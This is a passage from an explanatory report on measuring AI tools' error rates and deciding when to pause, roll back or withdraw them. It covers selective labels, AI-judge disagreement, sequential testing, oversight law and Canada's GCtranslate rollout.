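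The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A clerk who compares numbers and a colleague who reads for meaning might flag few of the same errors, even if together they found nearly all of them. For a useful estimate, both reviewers should check for the same kinds of errors, and neither should see the other's flags.

### When the outcome is visible only for some cases

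Nobody can look up whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working on this problem for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether AI could improve its lending, but it had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. The records showed whether approved applicants whom the AI would have rejected had defaulted, but there were no records for rejected applicants whom the AI would have approved, because they never received loans.

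This is the selective labels problem, which also prevents courts from learning whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. The problem can distort training as well as evaluation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on loan records learns only how likely people are to default if a loan officer has already judged them a good risk, not how likely people in general are to default.

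One partial remedy is to decide at random which cases come with AI advice. The figures in this table are invented.

| | With AI advice | Without AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 250 | 300 |
| Approved but defaulted | 60 | 50 |

Because the split was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. With AI advice, officers made 50 more loans and had ten more defaults, so 40 more loans went to people who repaid. The advice therefore prevented 40 wrong rejections and led to ten bad loans, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. The company still wouldn't know how many of the 250 rejected applicants would have repaid, so it couldn't calculate the officers' total error rate.

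The comparison assumes that the advice affects repayment only by changing the officer's decision. Counting the net gain as 30 also treats a default as no worse than a wrong rejection. D'Amour points out that a default mostly harms the lender, while a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, a judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a recommendation based on risk scores. In interim data covering 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not significantly improve the decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble if released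 without it.

A trial like this can only set upper and lower limits on the error rate of an AI that makes the decisions alone. Suppose the AI would have approved 60 of the applicants whom officers rejected. Whether they would have repaid is unknown, so the lower limit assumes that all 60 would have repaid and the upper limit that all 60 would have defaulted. The range is narrower when there are fewer such cases.

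If cases reach officers more or less at random, researchers can also compare strict officers with lenient ones, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes. The lenient officers' loans show whether some of the applicants whom strict officers would reject repay. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom every officer would reject. Some researchers assume that these applicants would have defaulted, which is reasonable if the officers are good judges but not if they share a prejudice.

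A lender could avoid these assumptions by approving a few applications at random and seeing who repays. It would lose some money, but a court that released dangerous defendants at random could put people at risk. Where such a test is unacceptable, it may be necessary to rely on experts' estimates, as in the cardiac arrest study by Shen and colleagues.

### What disagreement between AI systems can show

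The office could also have two AI systems check every letter, which would cost far less than a translator. But it couldn't assume that every disagreement is an error or that agreement proves accuracy.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who give different answers can't both be right if only one answer is right. If two AI checkers give opposite verdicts on 60 of the 1,000 letters, they have made at least 60 mistakes between them, so at least one checker has misjudged 30 or more. But we can't tell from the verdicts which checker that is, or how many of the letters are bad.

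Disagreement between models is also a good reason to look more closely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that found its first undetected error when the team tried a second model to save money and its answer differed from the original model's on one item. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how unlikely the first model's answer was under a second model. On a test of general knowledge, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. The method can therefore help choose which letters to check first, but it will miss many errors.

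Agreement between AI models is much weaker evidence, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some answers counted as wrong may be on pairs where people reasonably disagree, but the gap is still large.

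Taking a majority vote among models doesn't replace an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but without an answer key there was no way to know which one.

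Asking one model the same question repeatedly has similar limits. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models could answer difficult science questions very consistently and still often be wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. They ask each model about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The office could similarly ask its checkers whether a letter says that the recipient may appeal, and then whether it says that the recipient may not appeal.

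This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is wrong without contradicting itself. In the study, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset and models.

An AI judge can reduce the number of human checks, but only if someone first measures its errors. AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves and overrate weaker ones, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at most halve the number of known answers needed.

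Suppose the office pays a translator £1,200 to read the 60 letters on which its checkers disagree. The translator might find most of the serious errors, but the checkers could have missed the same errors in the other 940 letters. If the translator then checked 300 of those at random, for another £6,000, and found no errors, there could still be up to about nine bad letters among the 940, by the rule of three.

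## When should a staged deployment be paused or withdrawn?

In a staged deployment, an organisation extends a tool to more users or harder tasks in stages, deciding at each stage whether to continue. For each stage, it specifies who uses the tool, for which tasks and how often, how much harm an error could do, how people review the output, and what evidence would justify moving on. The office could have introduced its translation tool this way instead of using it for all 1,000 weekly letters at once.

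| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | One clerk | One team | The whole office |
| Letters | Appointment reminders | Also requests for documents | Also decisions and appeal rights |
| Letters a week | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Worst likely harm | A wasted journey | A late payment | A lost benefit or missed appeal |
| Review | A clerk, then a translator for every letter | A clerk, then a translator for a random sample | As in stage 2, but a translator reads every decision before it goes out |
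| Evidence for moving on | Few enough errors in reminders | Few enough errors in document requests | None, but checks continue |

The office needs new evidence at each stage because a tool that handles reminders well may still get appeal rights wrong.

Software companies work in a similar way. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary testing at Netflix, in which a small group of randomly chosen users gets a new version and the company compares their experience with that of people using the old one. For hospitals, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a proposal to introduce AI in four phases, covering safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. Netflix can check its results more easily than the office can, because its software can record how long each video takes to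 start, while the office has to pay a translator to find out whether a letter is right.

### Pausing, going back and withdrawing

Pausing a tool stops its use until it meets stated conditions, while withdrawing it ends its use. An organisation can also return to an earlier stage. For example, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary testing, in which a company halts a bad release and restores the previous version.

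Returning to an earlier stage makes sense when the problem affects only the newest users or tasks. If the tool fails on appeal letters, for example, the office can go back to using it for reminders and document requests. A pause is better when nobody knows how far the problem extends. Withdrawal makes sense when the tool cannot meet the office's standard at an acceptable cost.

In January 2025, Apple paused its AI summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps after some readers received a summary with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple kept the summaries for other apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025).

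The following month, an employee of the Japanese broadcaster NHK noticed that its AI-translated Chinese subtitles used China's name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK ended its AI subtitles in all nine languages that day, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). Readers of the Portuguese and Ukrainian subtitles lost them because of an error in the Chinese ones. However, NHK's president said the translations had proved unstable, so the broadcaster may have had other evidence against the service.

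### Testing the triggers

An organisation should decide what will trigger a pause before it has a reason to avoid pausing. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* recommends that public agencies specify in advance what would lead them to retrain or suspend an AI system. The office could use six triggers, three of which require no ground truth.

| Trigger | Needs ground truth? | First response |
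|---|---|---|
| An audit finds too many serious errors | Yes, for a random sample | Pause or return to an earlier stage |
| The reviewer catches too few seeded errors | Only for the planted errors | Change the review and hold back risky letters |
| Reviews are too short for reading | No | Check the letters again |
| Someone finds one grave error | Only for that letter | Pause that type of letter and look for copies of the error |
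| The supplier changes the model | No | Repeat the earlier tests |
| Qualified reviewers leave | No | Stop expanding, and pause if nobody replaces them |

An audit gives a range for the error rate. The upper bound is more useful for deciding whether to expand a deployment, and the lower bound for deciding whether to pause it. Suppose the office tolerates serious errors in 1% of approved letters. If it pauses whenever the upper bound is above 1%, it will pause even a perfect tool, because 30 clean letters in the first week give an upper bound of about 10%. If it waits for the lower bound to exceed 1%, it will need to find seven errors in 300 letters before pausing. The limit should be a rate rather than a count because any large rollout will produce some errors. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports errors in the first six months of Canada's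 GCTranslate.

A minimum hit rate on seeded errors can cause false alarms if the office plants too few. Suppose the minimum is 40% and the reviewer catches half of all errors. The reviewer would fall below the minimum by chance in about 17% of weeks with ten planted errors a week, and in about 6% with 50. A low hit rate is also evidence about the reviewer rather than the tool. If the reviewer's hit rate fell from 40% to 10%, the number of bad letters going out each week would rise from 12 to 18 even though the tool was no worse. The office might then need a different reviewer or a better aid rather than a different tool.

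Review times are easy to monitor, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes user response time among the indicators it suggests for hospitals. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read, and comparing it with a backtranslation takes about twice as long. A clerk who approves such letters in 20 seconds is not reading them, unless most of the text is a standard template. But a long review time doesn't prove that the clerk read the letter, because someone who knows about the timer can leave it open while doing something else.

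A single grave error can be enough for a pause if its cause is clear. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, makes a similar distinction. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, may be enough to link a drug to the harm. But some older people will have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug, so researchers have to compare heart attack rates with and without it. Similarly, if a translated letter says "you may not appeal" when the English says "you may appeal", the translation tool is clearly at fault, but someone can miss an appeal deadline for many reasons.

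One error is weak evidence of a tool's error rate. A tool that made a grave error in only one letter in 1,000 would still make at least one in most weeks. If the office stopped everything each time, it could hardly use any tool. It should instead pause the affected type of letter and check other letters for the same English sentence, because an error in a template may have reached hundreds of people.

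A new model version makes the old evidence unreliable, even if the new version is probably better. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every pre-deployment test after changing a model. The office can do this only if it knows about the change, so its contract should require notice. The office could also have the model translate the same 50 sentences every week and look for unusual changes in the output, which staff can do without knowing Spanish.

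A model's performance can also change even if the model itself doesn't. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. This is a good reason to keep auditing after the last stage of deployment, though it doesn't mean that 91% of translation tools will get worse.

If the office's only qualified translator leaves, the tool may work as well as before, but nobody can tell. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes an 1898 British railway rule about the small explosive charges placed on tracks to warn drivers of danger. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The office could similarly treat a missing audit as a failed one.

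### A sequential test

A sequential test lets the office check its evidence after every letter and stop as soon as the result is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an influential version during the Second World War. According to *Sequential Analysis*, American officials asked him to keep it in a restricted report because it was so useful to the war effort.

Suppose the office tolerates a 1% error rate among approved letters and wants to reject a tool with a 3% rate. It accepts a 5% risk of pausing the tool if the rate is 1%, and a 5% risk of passing it if the rate is 3%. A translator checks approved letters in random order, and the office keeps a score that starts at zero. In the formulas below, ln is the natural logarithm.

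Each letter with a serious error: ln(0.03 / 0.01) = +1.10

Each clean letter: ln(0.97 / 0.99) = −0.0204

Upper limit, where the office pauses: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = +2.94

Lower limit, where the tool passes: ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

An error adds a lot to the score because it is three times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 1%. A letter without an error subtracts little because it is about equally likely at both rates. The two limits come from a formula that Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* attributes to Wald and George Barnard.

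| Letters checked | Errors found | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | +2.95 | Pause |
| 100 | 1 | −0.92 | Keep checking |
| 145 | 0 | −2.96 | Pass |
| 200 | 1 | −2.96 | Pass |
| 300 | 4 | −1.65 | Keep checking |

The test needs about 300 checks on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 240 if it is 3%. A fixed-sample test would need about 520 checks to keep both risks at 5%. At the office's actual rate of 1.3%, the tool would pass about nine times out of ten, after an average of 360 checks, which would cost £7,200 at £20 a letter.

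A tool can pass even if its error rate is above 1%. By the rule of three, 145 clean letters are compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, and a tool with a rate of 1.8% would pass about half the time. If a translator catches only 60% of serious errors, a true rate of 3% would look like 1.8%, so a tool that should fail 95% of the time would instead pass about half the time. The office could reduce this risk by having two translators check each letter.

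The test also assumes that errors are independent. If three of the first 20 letters contain the same mistranslated template sentence, the office has found only one fault. It should still stop using the template, but the score would overstate the evidence against the tool by counting that fault three times.

The office can limit the harm during the test by checking letters faster. Suppose it approves 942 letters a week and 3% of them are bad. At 30 checks a week, it would need about eight weeks to complete 240 checks, and about 226 bad letters would go out in that time. At 120 checks a week, it would need two weeks, and about 57 bad letters would go out. The 240 checks would cost £4,800 either way.

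### Why not run an ordinary test every week?

An ordinary significance test has a 5% risk of a false alarm if the office runs it once. If the office runs it every week and stops at the first alarm, the risk grows because any of the tests could pick up an unlucky run of errors. *Sequential Analysis* gives the risk of at least one false alarm as 14% after five evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

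Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe an early remedy for the false alarms caused by repeatedly checking clinical trial data. McPherson showed that ten checks raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to nearly 20%, and that requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%. He added that researchers should plan the number and timing of the checks in advance. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues found that developers repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues recommend sequential tests, which limit the risk of a false alarm however often a developer checks.

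False alarms matter because each one interrupts the service, and staff may start to ignore the trigger.

### What would people get instead?

Pausing a translation tool may leave people with no translation at all. In April 2025, the US National Weather Service stopped translating forecasts and warnings because its contract with an AI company had lapsed. The AI had replaced manual translation by bilingual forecasters, which the service had called unsustainable. O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*, reports that during a deadly tornado outbreak in Kentucky in 2021, a Spanish-speaking family ignored an English alert because they did not understand it, but took shelter when the same alert came in Spanish.

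Newsday (2025) reported that the service resumed translation later that month after renewing the contract. Members of Congress said the interruption had created a "dangerous gap" in the *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

An office deciding whether to pause or withdraw an AI translation tool should compare it with what people would get without it. Suppose the office used to send its letters in English, and 10% of recipients misunderstood something important. A tool that got 3% of letters wrong would probably be an improvement. If the office used to pay translators who got 0.5% wrong, the same tool would be much worse. Few offices know the error rate of their old system, so the auditor should check some of the old letters as well as the new ones.

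The comparison should also include whether people can tell that something is wrong. People who receive a letter in English know that they cannot read it and may ask a neighbour for help, but they have no reason to ask if the letter is in fluent Spanish and gives the wrong deadline. A bad translation can therefore do more harm than none, even though translation helps most people.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment both helps and harms. Under the FDA draft guidance, committees that monitor trials should consider a treatment's possible benefits before recommending that a trial end early. They can also recommend smaller changes, such as excluding a high-risk group, lowering the dose or telling participants about a new danger. The office could likewise stop using the tool for appeal letters, or put an interpreter's phone number on every letter.

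### Who chooses the thresholds?

The formulas don't determine whether the office should tolerate 1% or 0.1%, because that depends on how much harm it is willing to risk to other people. NHK's decision also involved a value judgement. The subtitles used the name that Chinese speakers in China would recognise, but NHK, as a Japanese public broadcaster, found it unacceptable.

Setting both risks in the sequential test at 5% is also a value judgement. This assumes that pausing a good tool is no worse than keeping a bad one, although a needless pause mostly costs the office money, while a bad tool mostly harms the people the office writes to. The FDA draft guidance says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If the office accepted a 10% risk of a needless pause, the upper limit would fall from 2.94 to 2.25, and a third error would trigger a pause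 if it came within the first 54 letters instead of the first 20.

The office should write these thresholds down in advance, even though the numbers may be arbitrary and look more scientific than they are. Without thresholds, it still has to decide when to stop, and it usually does so after an embarrassing error or when stopping would be inconvenient. Written thresholds also let others challenge the numbers. The people who receive the letters should help choose them, since they bear most of the harm.

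### Can an organisation still stop?

After a few years, an office may rely on a tool too much to stop using it. The bilingual caseworker has left, the budget is based on cheap translation, and other departments depend on the letters. The weather service discovered how hard it is to stop when its contract lapsed. An office can make stopping easier by continuing to send some letters to a translator, keeping a contract for urgent work and occasionally practising a pause. It should subtract the cost of these measures from the savings when it decides whether to buy the tool.

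Someone also needs the authority to stop the tool. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. That figure is rough because incident reports may not mention every stop. In cases of informational, economic or societal harm where someone could have stopped the AI system, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional rather than technical. The office has a similar problem, since any clerk is able to stop sending letters to the tool but may not be allowed to.

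The office could let any clerk, caseworker or translator pause a type of letter immediately after finding a grave error. Restarting should be harder, and a named person whose budget doesn't depend on the tool should make that decision. Clinical trials address a similar conflict of interest by having an independent committee review the results and advise the company running the trial. According to the FDA draft guidance, the committee's members should agree on a charter before they see any results. A small office doesn't need a committee, but it could ask its auditor to report to someone other than the manager who bought the tool.

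People who raise an alarm also need a response. Perez describes a fire scare on the London Underground in 2013, when passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, got no response and climbed out onto the track. A clerk who reports a bad letter and gets no reply may stop reporting them.

### Letters waiting and letters already sent

Stopping a system can be dangerous if nobody has planned what happens next. Perez gives the example of a freight train carrying crude oil that was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. After the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

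An office that pauses its translation tool can also cause harm if letters sit in a queue while the deadlines in them approach. Its plan for a pause should specify which letters go to a translator at once, which can wait and who can extend a deadline. If 100 of the 1,000 weekly letters contained a deadline and each translation cost £60, the office would need £6,000 a week to translate them. The other letters could go out in English with a short Spanish notice explaining how to reach an interpreter.

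The office must also deal with the letters it has already sent. In eight weeks it would have posted 7,536 approved letters, and paying a translator £20 to reread each one would cost about £150,000. If the error came from a template, the office could search its archive for the English sentence and write to everyone affected. If the errors were scattered, it could send every recipient the same notice, written by a professional translator, saying that an earlier letter may be wrong and that the office has extended the deadline. The notice would need only one translation, but someone must be willing to reopen decisions that people didn't appeal because of an error in their letter.

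To find the affected letters, the office needs to keep each letter's English original, translation, date and model version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends version control and an audit trail for every update, along with a plan for returning to the previous version.

### What should allow a restart?

Aviation offers a model for deciding when a paused system can restart. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. Perez explains that the US order set no date for the planes' return. The US regulator lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying a software change and other corrections that each plane needed before it could fly. Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and other documents on AI governance, and found that none fully explained when a stopped system could resume.

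Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep its news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, which no sample of summaries could prove, however large. But Apple's planned changes were too weak. Silicon Republic reported that the company would label the feature as a beta version prone to errors, put the summaries in italics and make them easier to switch off. These changes would warn readers about errors but not make the summaries more accurate.

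The office could require an explanation of the fault, a fix, correct translations of the mistranslated sentences, and a new sequential test that starts from a score of zero. It should run this test at an earlier stage, where a translator reads every letter before it goes out. If the supplier cannot explain the fault, switching to a different tool may be better than restarting this one.

Repeating the test without fixing anything would undermine it. A tool with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The office should therefore decide in advance how many failures will lead to withdrawal.

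A tool can also become too expensive to use safely. If a translator has to read every letter at £20 each, and a fresh translation costs £60, the tool saves at most £40 a letter. If the translator's corrections, the clerk's time and the licence together cost more than £40 a letter, the office should withdraw the tool even if no bad letter ever gets through.

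## What do laws require, and what have real deployments done?

Laws and government policies on AI often require a person to oversee a tool, and some require an organisation to stop using it if it proves dangerous. The main European, American and Canadian rules do not set an error rate at which use must stop, so an organisation that wants a numerical limit has to choose its own.

### The EU's AI Act

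The AI Act applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness of automation bias offers limited protection against it. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who had learned about the bias still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Article 15 may help a reviewer more, because it requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. However, accuracy measured in the developer's own tests may not hold for the documents a particular office handles.

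Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

This amounts to a duty to pause, but it begins only when an organisation has reason to suspect a problem. An office whose staff cannot read its letters may never have such a reason. A blind audit or seeded errors could provide evidence of a problem, but Article 26 does not require either. It also does not specify the conditions for restarting.

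None of these three articles binds anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

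These duties will not apply to most translation and summary tools unless the tools influence a decision on the list. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The table applies these rules to some typical tools, although regulators and courts may apply them differently.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
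|---|---|---|
| The office's letter translator | Probably not | Translating letters is not a listed use |
| Translator for the first documents in an asylum file | Probably not | This is preparatory work |
| Summary that officials use to decide asylum claims | Probably, if it influences decisions | Helping officials examine asylum claims is a listed use |
| Summary that judges use to establish facts | Probably | Helping judges interpret facts is a listed use |
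| Note-taking tool for social workers | Depends on the use | It could qualify if it helps decide who gets public services |
| Tool that assesses who qualifies for benefits | Yes | This is a listed use |

The Act therefore treats a tool that helps decide someone's benefits very differently from one that translates the letter about the decision. But if the translation gives the wrong appeal deadline, the person can lose the same benefits.

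### American and Canadian rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give those affected a way to appeal. They must also have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly, and must discontinue the system if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

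An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements, and small pilots can be exempt. Exempting pilots makes it easier to test new tools, but measuring errors also takes the least effort during a pilot. An agency that skips this step won't know how often the tool is wrong when it decides whether to expand its use.

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a narrower rule in 2024 for health providers and insurers that receive its funding. They must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language. A clerk who reads no Spanish could not be that reviewer. The rule would not stop every error, since professional translators in experiments missed more than a third of the planted ones.

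Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people or businesses. Departments must rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale and monitor its results. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable. A tool that translates letters about decisions officials have already made would probably fall outside both the directive and the EU's high-risk list.

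### Can oversight rules make bad tools look safe?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some required that officials have discretion to override an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies then do harm because a promise of human oversight lets governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the output rather than on the agency that chose the tool or the company that sold it.

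Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The office example supports the argument. Review lowers the share of its letters with a serious error only from 2% to 1.3%. If 2% is too many for letters about people's benefits, 1.3% probably is too. But a manager who can point to a reviewer may never have to ask whether the error rate is acceptable, because the review makes the process look safe whether it stops eight errors a week or none.

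Human oversight sometimes works. Call screeners in Allegheny County, for example, often corrected wrong risk scores. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could submit such results as evidence. But the screeners' success came to light only because a fault had shown them wrong scores for some time. Few agencies have comparable data before they introduce a tool, so they would need to run a small trial with planted errors.

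Another reply is to build better institutions around unreliable overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective, and proposes principles borrowed from democratic government, such as collective decisions, limited terms and the possibility of legal challenge. Green also wants institutions to carry more of the burden, so the two disagree less than they first seem to.

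The most practical objection is that staff may not wait for approval. If an agency takes two years to review a translation tool, its employees can paste documents into a free one in the meantime, with no oversight. Canada's government had this problem before it built its own translator.

### How Canada introduced GCtranslate

Demand for the services of Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for federal departments, fell by 17% in 2023–24 even though departments were producing more text, according to internal documents that Reevely and Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, obtained through an access-to-information request. The Bureau concluded that public servants were turning to free online tools, which could put sensitive government data on servers abroad. For much of this text, the realistic alternative to an official AI translator was therefore an unofficial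 one, and the government's decision to build its own should be judged against that alternative.

The Bureau's parent department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, launched the tool for its own staff on 10 June 2025. In late September the government renamed it GCtranslate and extended it to five more organisations, including the federal police and the finance department. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), this pilot is meant to prepare the tool for use across the government. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run, later joined the pilot as the seventh organisation.

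Zepporah Toh, a senior director at the department, described the approach as "start small, scale fast" in the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026). Executives wanted the tool quickly, and Toh's team did not have time for all the usual documents, committees and approval steps. Toh thought some of those steps were unnecessary and would have delayed the tool by two or three years. Green worries about this sort of haste, though staff would have kept using the free tools in the meantime.

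The wider rollout began on 30 April 2026 and is due to continue in steps until March 2027. According to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, 69 federal organisations could use GCtranslate by 30 June, and it had translated about 380 million words since its launch. The Bureau's professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to March 2026.

About 70% of the words GCtranslate translated went from English into French, so its mistakes mainly affect French speakers. The other 30% went from French into English, compared with 7% of the professionals' work for departments. The difference could mean that more public servants now write in French and use the tool to produce the English, which would be a benefit in a country with two official languages. English speakers could also be using it to read what their colleagues write.

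### What the evidence for expanding looked like

The government expanded GCtranslate from one department to the whole public service after calling the pilot a success. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a presentation for staff, reports that in the first department the tool averaged 800 users a day, translated a million words a day and satisfied more than 90% of its users. These figures show that people wanted the tool, but they don't measure how often it was wrong.

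The Canadian government trained the tool on eight billion words of the Bureau's own translations. Its announcement, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), says that translators assess the quality of the results and that the government will periodically retrain the model on data that professionals have selected. Checks by professional translators are the right kind of evidence, but the announcement gives no error rate, sample size or standard that the tool had to meet.

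The Bureau could measure the error rate with little work. Its translators could compare 300 random passages of 300 words each with their sources. That is 90,000 words, less than 0.04% of what the Bureau's professionals translate in a year. If they found no serious errors, the upper bound would be about 1% of passages, by the rule of three. Most offices that use machine translation would have to hire someone to do this, but the Bureau had 683 translators in March 2026, although that figure includes some managers who do not translate.

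### Which texts need a professional?

On 21 May 2026, three weeks into the rollout, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* made the tool the default AI translator for routine internal texts. Departments must have a professional translator review high-impact translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. The notice also strongly recommends reviewing GCtranslate's output in general to ensure equal quality in both languages, but does not specify who should do it.

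The Translation Bureau's presentation for staff gives more detailed advice. It lists laws, Cabinet documents, health advisories, contracts and everything for public release as texts in which errors could have serious consequences, and describes AI as suitable for informal emails, invitations to internal meetings, personal notes and minutes. The Bureau's public web page *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* suggests asking whether an error could mislead someone, damage a reputation, lead to a complaint or lawsuit, endanger health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. If so, a professional should review the AI translation or do the whole translation.

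This is a sensible way to divide the work, because someone who reads only English can judge how much harm a mistake would do even if they could never find one. It works less well for routine text. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a message announcing the tool to staff, warns that it may make errors, but an employee who reads little French can do no more with that warning than the clerk can with Spanish. Some internal texts also carry serious risks, such as an email telling French-speaking staff how to handle a dangerous chemical. A sender who asked the Bureau's questions would send that email to a professional, but senders may not stop to ask them.

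The notice is much more precise about adoption than about errors. Each institution has 90 days from receiving the tool to confirm that it has followed the notice, and the Secretariat will contact senior officials at those that have not. The Secretariat also promises to monitor the tool's performance closely and reassess the requirement within two years, but it sets no error rate at which departments would have to stop or return to an earlier stage. A reassessment at the two-year limit would come in May 2028, more than a year after the planned end of the rollout, when departments may find it hard to manage without the tool.

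### Errors and missing reviewers

In November 2026, MobileSyrup reported that GCtranslate had made a large number of translation errors in its first six months. The tool had translated 142 million words by the time of Toh's talk, a few months after the launch, so a large number of errors was almost inevitable. At a rate of one serious error per 100,000 words, it would already have made about 1,400. Yet for 300-word letters, that rate would mean about one bad letter in 330, which is better than the office manages after review. It also matters which errors reached people who acted on them.

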